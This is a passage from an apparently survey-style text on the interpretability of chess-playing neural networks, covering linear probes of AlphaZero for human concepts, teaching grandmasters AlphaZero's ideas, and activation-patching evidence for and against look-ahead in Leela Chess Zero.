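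Some concepts stayed hard to read, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few scored close to zero throughout. A disproportionate number of these failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the probe's weights may be responsible. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe may need more activations to track them.

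In 12 of the probes' most extreme errors, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because its search always continues through a series of exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe's "error" in these positions came from this difference in what the two programs' evaluations need to cover.

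McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material became important first in training, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. All these results are correlations, as they acknowledge. A probe can't distinguish a concept from another feature that usually accompanies it, and a concept that predicts the evaluation might not be part of how the network computes it.

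### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's games

Probes that use human labels can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts. A version of the work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which examines many lines of play and settles on one. If it chose that line because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

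v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations for the positions after t steps of the chosen and the rejected line. Among the directions that satisfy this, they took the one with the smallest total weight. If the chosen line gained space and the rejected lines did not, for example, v might measure space. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

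A layer has thousands of activations and a line of play has only a few positions, so some direction in the layer will usually fit those positions even if it represents no meaningful concept. Schut and colleagues used several filters to remove these chance fits and to select concepts that might be new to people.

1. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Any concept that explained the difference was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late.
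2. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that best exemplified the concept. It trained on some of these positions and had to improve on the others by more than a student trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
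3. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both of the last two filters. Many of the rejected directions may have been accidents, so this figure does not show that people could learn only 2 per cent of what AlphaZero knows. The novelty filter compares the positions that arise in two sets of games rather than players' ideas, so a grandmaster might already know a concept that passed it.

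Grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then took part in the study. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

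| Grandmaster | Correct before instruction | Correct after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the group solved 13 of 52 puzzles before instruction and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the fourth player solved one more puzzle than before.

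In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White in one variation. Provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is unusual. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before instruction and two of four afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before instruction but missed it in a later one.

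All four players improved, but the experiment had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the second test. Schut and colleagues mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty. Answers were scored by agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could also lose a point for an equally good move.

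Even so, this is the strongest evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman chess program has learned. The players were among the best in the world, even a slightly weaker AlphaZero did not prefer the moves they were shown, and just a few examples of each concept seem to have helped. But the players learned from examples and nobody has stated the concepts as rules, so this falls short of what Shapiro achieved for his two endgames.

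### Why concepts fade in deeper layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Using positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 sorted by theme, they trained probes for six of the themes. One was the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away.

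In the early layers, the best probes were correct about 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, their accuracy had usually fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, and guessing would score 50. Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that later layers increasingly use "alien" representations.

The high accuracy in early layers may come more from the input than from human-like concepts. An outpost or an open file depends only on where the pieces stand, and the network receives that information at its first layer. Lomasov and colleagues do not report how accurate their probes would be on the input or on an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 85 per cent accuracy reflects what the network learned.

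The later layers might discard information once the network has used it. For each move, this network only has to estimate the chance of winning, and two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations from which it computes that estimate. By layer 15, the network may have accounted for an outpost's effect on that chance without keeping a separate record of the outpost. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall in AlphaZero for threats and the difference in material. They suggested that the later layers had either discarded the information or encoded it in a way that a linear probe cannot read.

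An experiment in Pálsson (2024), *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, shows that linear probes can miss information that a network's activations contain. Pálsson trained a network to compress chess positions into a small number of activations and then reconstruct them. As training went on, it became easier to tell from the reconstruction whether White still had a queen. The network built the reconstruction only from the compressed layer, so this information must have passed through that layer. A small neural network used as a probe on the layer tracked the improvement, but a linear probe did not.

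However, a more flexible probe does not always score higher. Lomasov and colleagues' third probe was a small neural network that read the activations for the whole board and the move. It could have matched their logistic regression, a linear method, by using only the activations that the regression used, but it scored 12 to 17 percentage points lower on standard chess. That gap must come from the difficulty of training the probe, not from missing information.

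Concepts remain detectable in the last layers of at least one strong chess network, AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues checked their method on the Strategic Test Suite, and their directions separated the suite's themes correctly in 90 to 92 per cent of test comparisons in those layers. Lomasov and colleagues used an adapted version of this method, among others. AlphaZero and the network they studied differ in design and training, so it is hard to say why only one shows the decline. But the decline cannot simply be a result of playing well, since AlphaZero is very strong.

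A drop in probe accuracy is not enough to show that the deeper layers of the searchless network are alien. Researchers would have to find out what those layers encode, show that it affects the network's moves, and then try and fail to teach it to people.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the network had memorised standard patterns. Experts chose 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each theme. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on standard positions to find a single direction in the activations.

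| Theme | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

In Lomasov and colleagues' results, probe accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points on Chess960, and by 10 or more in only 4 of 18 comparisons. They describe this as a drop of 10 to 20 per cent and take it as a sign of memorisation. The drop may instead come from the probes, which were trained on standard chess and may depend on clues that usually accompany a theme there. If the network had only memorised standard positions, the probes should have done no better than chance on Chess960. They were right more than 70 per cent of the time, so much of what they detect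 carries over to unfamiliar positions.

### What a network encodes and what it relies on

The version of Stockfish that Pálsson studied could evaluate a position with a neural network or with an older function that programmers had written by hand using named concepts. A weighted sum of these concepts explained about half of the variation in the network's evaluations. The other half could come from features that people have no name for, or from familiar concepts combined in ways that a weighted sum cannot express. For instance, a passed pawn usually matters more when few pieces remain.

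The network and the hand-written function gave some concepts very different weights. King safety had less than a quarter as much influence on the network as on the hand-written function, while passed pawns had somewhat more. Pálsson looked at two positions where the hand-written function favoured the attacker because the defender's king was exposed. The network correctly favoured the defender, by a small margin. In another position, the network's evaluation accounted for a coming knight fork, which the hand-written function would have needed a search to find.

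Pálsson then tested whether probe accuracy shows how much a network relies on a concept. For each of six concepts, such as the advantage of the bishop pair, he trained one network normally and another without any positions that contained the concept. He then had the two networks play each other and measured the concept's importance by the difference in their results. The correlation between importance and probe accuracy was about 0.7, so accuracy accounted for roughly half of the variation in importance, though six concepts are too few for a precise figure. Removing positions from training also affects more than one internal feature, so the difference in results is only an indirect measure of what the network uses.

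*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, preprint dated November 2026) shows the gap more directly. It examines Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. For the same position, and with the same weights, Maia-2 may predict a blunder at a low rating and the best move at a high one. Linear probes for 172 concepts were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed across the 11 rating settings.

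Maia-2 receives the board as input, so the 96 per cent is not remarkable in itself. The more important result is that move quality varied with no change in probe accuracy, which shows that a network can encode a threat and still choose a move that does not address it.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into moves. On new positions where Maia-2 had tended to blunder at low settings, this raised its accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Strengthening features related to the relevant concept, without retraining, raised accuracy to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for random features. The low-rating activations evidently contained enough information to find most of the best moves. These results do not show that Maia-2 normally adjusts its play in the last layer, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim that it does.

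### Hex, Go and features without labels

In Hex, two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Charles Lovering and colleagues probed an AlphaZero-style Hex network and also tested it on positions that it could play correctly only by using a particular concept. According to Pálsson, the researchers could read long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term ones in the last layers. During training, the program with search passed the tests for a concept before probes could find it in the network. Search seems to have found the right moves first, and the network then learned from them.

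Researchers have also taken labels from what people write about games. In "Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations" (2022), Nicholas Tomlin, Andre He and Dan Klein trained probes on Go networks to predict which technical terms a commentator would use about a position. One such term is *atari*, a threat to capture stones on the next move. Probes on the later layers predicted the terms best, both in a network trained to imitate people and in one trained by reinforcement learning. The searchless chess network showed the opposite pattern.

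Other studies first extract features from the network and then look for descriptions of them. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the computation of a Leela Chess Zero network into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For some of these features, they wrote a rule for what the feature seemed to detect. They then used random positions to measure the rule's precision (the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule) and recall (the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active).

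| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A check that wins a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The descriptions work very well for simple facts about the board and less well for tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to the network spreading one human concept over several narrower features. Three chess players rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for individual neurons. However, only selected features had rules, so the results do not show what share of the network people could describe.

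*Chessformer* (2026) describes the features of Maia-3, another network in the Maia series, as highly interpretable. The features in each layer are in arbitrary order, so the paper shows the first 20 from each to avoid picking the best examples. However, the descriptions are based on the positions that activate each feature most strongly, and a feature may respond to other things when it is weakly active.

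A network with readable features can still make an elementary mistake. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, a queen capture gives immediate checkmate, but Leela assigned it a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture. They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a pawn on g2 as a defender.

### From strong networks to perfect play

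AlphaZero developed many features that people recognise, although it had no human games to learn from. The argument from storage space had left open whether a network that cannot memorise chess would do this. Finding concepts in these networks does not show that a perfect player would need any, because the networks all make mistakes and endgame tablebases play perfectly without concepts.

It is harder to predict how such networks would change if they came closer to perfect play. As AlphaZero's play improved during training, most concepts became easier to read from the network, but Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which concerns how different pieces work together, became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. If perfect play depends on very many exceptions, a stronger network might rely less on broad concepts, or it might keep them and add the exceptions.

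Endgames would allow a direct test, because tablebases show which of a network's moves are mistakes. Researchers could check whether concepts are easier to read in the positions the network plays correctly. They could also repeat Schut and colleagues' study with lines that a tablebase proves to be winning or drawing, so that the right answers would no longer depend on AlphaZero's evaluations. The study used positions from AlphaZero's own games, which are little help in understanding wins that take hundreds of moves. If players learned from tablebase lines to win Stiller's ending of rook and knight against two knights, that would be good evidence against the view that its long wins have no explanation.

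## Testing by intervention whether networks look ahead

A network can encode pins or passed pawns by describing only the current position. To look ahead, it must also compute possible future positions, so look-ahead would show that it uses a transition model. The best-known evidence comes from activation patching and similar interventions on Leela Chess Zero's policy network. These interventions can also have large effects on a network that is only a lookup table, so it helps to know first what they would show in such a network.

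### Patching a table

Suppose a programmer writes the chart of counters as a network with one exact-match unit per pile, so that a pile of 4 gives "take one" and a pile of 5 gives "take two". If a researcher runs the network on a pile of 4 but replaces its activations with those from a pile of 5, the output becomes "take two". In general, if eᵢ is the list of activations for position i and the matrix M holds the stored moves, patching in the activations from position j changes the output from M eᵢ to M eⱼ, the move stored for position j.

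Patching the activations of a network that acts as a lookup table can completely determine its output, but this shows only that the network uses its activations. The table contains no rule and computes no future moves. An effect from patching is therefore weak evidence of looking ahead by itself.

More specific results would rule out a lookup table. Each position in a table has its own unit, so patching one entry reveals nothing about the others. The table also has no activations that represent what might happen on a square later. Suppose two chess positions differ only by a pawn on h6. Patching the input at h6 makes the table output the other position's move. Patching it at h4 does nothing, because h4 is the same in both positions, even if the best line ends with a rook on h4.

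The test positions must be new to the network, not just to the probe. A network that worked as a lookup table could store a whole line of best play for each position, all in the same code. A probe trained on some of those entries could then read future moves from the others, but not for a position that had no entry.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without the search that the engine normally adds. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search. The network has a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for one square and leave the others alone.

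In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn from h7. This opens the h-file, and White mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tested Leela on puzzles chosen so that a network could not easily solve them by recognising a familiar shape. The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess. A puzzle was kept only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of them more than 10 per cent. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the continuation was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

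For the patching, they needed a slightly altered version of each position. A program tried small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and chose one that ruined the solution according to Leela but hardly affected the weak network. In the example, the change was on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. For a move with probability p,

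log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because the two inputs differ nowhere else. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, because the network computes a move's score from its start and end squares. In the middle layers, it was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55.

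If h4 helps to decide a move to g6, information has to travel between the two squares, and in a transformer, attention heads carry it. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, and each computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much every square receives from every other. One head in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square, or from h4 to g6 in the example.

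Jenner and colleagues set that weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Some attention heads seem to help work out what a future move would achieve. Leela has 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. A rook head, for example, connects a square with the squares a rook could reach from it. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the type of piece that would make the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or for a random square, made little difference. Of all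 the results, this comes closest to showing that the network uses a transition model, because it concerns what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached.

They also trained a probe to find the third move's square. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

where h_y is the list of activations for y and h₁ is the list for the first move's square. Training sets the matrices U and V, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. On puzzles left out of its training, it was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a network with random weights, so little of its success came from learning where third moves usually land.

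A look-up table could not produce these results. The puzzles come from human games, while Leela trained on games it played against itself, so it had probably seen very few of the puzzle positions. The same head still carried the same kind of information in thousands of puzzles.

However, the evidence covers a narrow set of positions. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. Where the squares differed, the effects were smaller, and the important weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. In a post about the work, Jenner says the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions. He also distinguishes look-ahead, which can follow a single line, from search, which compares several. The experiments did not test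 for search.

### Patterns that span several moves

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the same results as pattern recognition, an idea its author had already set out in the comments on Jenner's post. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would choose the move too often at first, but with more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate.

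A network that relied on a memorized pattern would also need information about h4, so patching that square would damage its play just as it damaged Leela's. The critic argues that such a network would differ from one that looks ahead when a position contains an exception absent from the training games. If no training game contained a bishop blocking on h6, the network would still favor the sacrifice, even though following the moves one by one would reveal the block.

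The critic looked for this difference in chess problems, whose composers try to make solutions hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems, 1,895 had normal rules, only one winning move, and a solution that Stockfish confirmed. Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of those 1,895.

People find long mates harder than short ones, but Leela found the first move more often in the longer mates. Its network also estimates the chance of winning, which should be close to 100 per cent if it has seen a forced mate. The estimate was about 40 per cent in the mates Leela solved and 30 per cent in those it missed, whatever their length. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate dropped to zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

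The result on length is not very informative because, as the critic suggests, composers may put their most surprising first moves in short problems. The low estimates are better evidence, and suggest that in many of these problems Leela chose the right move without finding the mate.

Jenner largely agreed with that reading. He replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because it looked natural. He had tried to exclude such cases from his own puzzles by discarding any whose first move the weak network could find. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected positions that networks are bad at. The two datasets therefore test different things. Leela's low confidence in composed problems does not show how it solves tactical puzzles from ordinary games, and it may solve those puzzles without being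 able to calculate in unfamiliar positions.

By the end of the exchange, the critic and Jenner disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. The critic accepted that look-ahead might occasionally contribute. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

They still disagreed about where recognition ends and calculation begins. The critic believes a network must reach a turning point, after which a general algorithm replaces much of its stored knowledge. Jenner sees a continuous range from a literal look-up table to exhaustive search with no heuristics, and places Leela far from both ends. For example, a network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4, on any square of that file, or anywhere on the board. Each step covers more new cases,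 but none is obviously the point where recognition becomes calculation.

The critic proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but leaving one type of mate out of the examples for the second task. A network that could follow its own moves to the end would still predict those mates, whereas one that relied on patterns would not. Jenner expected the network to pass if the missing type was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. He also thought the result would depend on how much computation the two tasks shared, so even this test might not establish whether the network looks ahead.

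A pattern that includes "after the pawn captures, the rook can reach h4" already encodes some of the consequences of moves. So on either account, Leela has at least a partial transition model for some tactics. It is still unclear how far that model extends to combinations of moves that training did not cover.

### Longer lines and second choices

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated the experiments on longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's square affected the correct first move in most of the groups he tested. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, a probe on Leela did better than one on a random network, but its accuracy was low.

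The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent replied on the first move's square and the player's next move went to a different square, as in the g6 puzzle. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head stood out. The layer 12 head was also more important in puzzles that led to mate, while another head in the same layer was more important in the rest.

Such specialisation is consistent with pattern matching. But Cruz also found that the first of these heads responded to the same arrangement of squares later in the line, at moves three to five or five to seven. If Leela had learned each tactic separately, it would be surprising for one head to respond at different distances into the future, so at least part of the mechanism seems to be general. Cruz says he cannot determine whether it is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

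He also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which Leela divided most of its probability about equally between two first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. So Leela processes information about both continuations. This doesn't show that it compares them, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, and lowering the probability of one favourite automatically raises that of the other.

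### Solutions that later layers override

A network may compute the right continuation and still play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) fed Leela's activations after each layer into the part of the network that normally turns the final activations into moves. This technique, the logit lens, shows which move the network would choose if it skipped the remaining layers. In a tournament among these versions, the rating rose with depth, from 351 before the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

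Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the full network did not. With filters like Jenner's, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. In the forgotten set, 45.6 per cent of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

An intermediate layer might have found the correct move in a forgotten puzzle by chance, because some of these layers are biased towards captures and checks, and more than three quarters of the correct moves in these puzzles give check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's tests on forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, though a smaller one than in solved puzzles. A probe correctly identified that square in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles and 90 per cent of solved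 ones. In one mate in two, setting the single weight in layer 12 to zero reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

These tests make luck a poor explanation for the forgotten puzzles as a whole, but the look-ahead they detect is not the only reason the intermediate layers found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues also examined puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the weight moved it out of first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, and in the rest something else was enough to keep it there.

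The full network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles. To see how its preferences changed with depth, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's hand-written scores for concepts such as king safety. For each layer and each concept c, they computed

Δc = Σₘ π(m) [ c(sₘ) − c(s) ]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, s is the current position and sₘ is the position after m. The result is the average change in the concept that the layer's choices would bring about. The early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. The later ones gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

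They then changed the activations at the second-to-last layer so that the output gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves suppresses correct solutions, but aggressive play usually works in puzzles, so bolder play should help with many of them anyway. Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, even though these had no earlier solution to recover.

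Leela's network learns to match the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so the network's preference for safety does not come directly from its training target. Positions like these probably never arose in training, and the preference may carry over from ordinary games, where it works well. With enough search, the complete engine also finds the solutions.

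Leela's internal look-ahead does not reliably match even a one-move search. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. A program that tried both moves on the board and compared the two evaluations would nearly always have picked the correct one. A tablebase player cannot make this mistake, because it chooses moves only by comparing their exact results.

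Researchers have also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported it in "Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" (2025), and Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues published further work in 2026. Sandmann and colleagues count both among the studies showing that a learned algorithm affects a network's output. They add that such work has focused on how these algorithms work when they succeed, so less is known about how they fail.

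Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan can be a single sequence of actions with predictable results, whereas a chess plan has to work against every reply. The difference in network architecture may also matter. The Sokoban network in a 2024 study by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Adam Gleave is recurrent, which means it applies the same weights repeatedly and can reuse one procedure for each step of a plan. Leela's 15 layers each have their own weights and run once, which could be one reason why Cruz found distant moves harder to read with probes. In the comments on Jenner's post, a reader made a similar suggestion about Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network, which seemed to gain little from having more than about eight layers.

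### Placebos and a mislabelled head

Work on the same searchless network gives a reason for caution in interpreting patching. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, studies absolute pins, in which a piece cannot legally move because it would expose its own king. A linear probe detected these pins much better from the network's activations than from the board input, from an untrained network or with random labels. The researchers then shifted the activations along the difference between the average activations for positions with and without a pin, which changed the network's estimate of the chance of winning.

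That would normally count as evidence that the network uses its representation of pins. As a control, the researchers tried a direction for the broader property that a king stands in line with a bishop, rook or queen. A change of the same size along this direction had a larger effect, even though it was nearly at right angles to the pin direction. Changes along the pin direction also often altered the estimate but rarely altered the recommended move. The probe was most accurate at one layer, while patching had its largest effect at another.

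The placebo is itself relevant to chess, because an absolute pin always involves such a line and a king that shares a line with an enemy queen may be in danger even without a pin. Although the comparison does not show that the network ignores pins, it does show that a large effect does not identify which concept caused it. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this, because most of them have no particular connection with the game.

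Jenner and colleagues used stricter comparisons than random directions. They compared the third move's square with whichever other square mattered most, and heads for the right piece with heads for other pieces. But they measured changes in log odds, not how often Leela changed its move. If a correct move started at 90 per cent and its log odds fell by 1.88, it would still have a probability of about 58 per cent.

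*Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026) shows how a misleading interpretation can pass several good checks. It examines the smallest version of Maia-3, a 5-million-parameter network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level, in positions where a knight can attack the enemy king and queen at once. Under the logit lens, the forking move's score usually jumped at the attention step of one layer. This happened for about 92 per cent of the forks but only 18 per cent of second-best moves. Removing one head from that layer displaced the fork as the network's top choice in 62 of 100 positions, while removing any other head did so in at most 11.

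The head looked like a fork detector. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* then tested it on other kinds of move. The table gives the average change in a move's score when the head is removed, measured before the network converts scores to probabilities. A negative number means that the head normally raises the score.

| Move | Change without the head |
|---|---|
| Knight forks king and queen | −2.78 |
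| Good knight move that creates a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good knight move that attacks nothing new | −0.30 |
| Pawn forks king and queen | +0.10 |
| Bad knight move that creates a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad knight move that attacks nothing new | +0.78 |

Removing the head hardly affected pawn forks, which a fork detector should also respond to. The head deals with knight moves in general, raising the scores of useful ones and lowering the scores of pointless ones. Part 3 renames it a "knight move auditor".

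The new name also needs further testing. In this table, "good" moves are those Maia-3 ranked first and "bad" moves are those it ranked low. The head contributes to those rankings, so removing it would tend to lower the scores of good moves and raise those of bad ones even if the head had nothing to do with move quality. Ratings from a strong engine, or from a tablebase in endgames, would provide an independent measure of quality. The difference between real and empty threats is harder to explain by the head's effect on the rankings, because it depends partly on what the knight attacks.

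The fork interpretation lasted because every position in the first sample contained a strong knight move, which made it impossible to tell the effect of forks from that of knight moves. Similarly, in most of Jenner's puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares their moves used and found that the head in layer 12 plays its special role mainly when this happens. It is therefore safer to say that the head helps with certain forcing tactics than to call it a general mechanism for moving information about future moves back to the current one.
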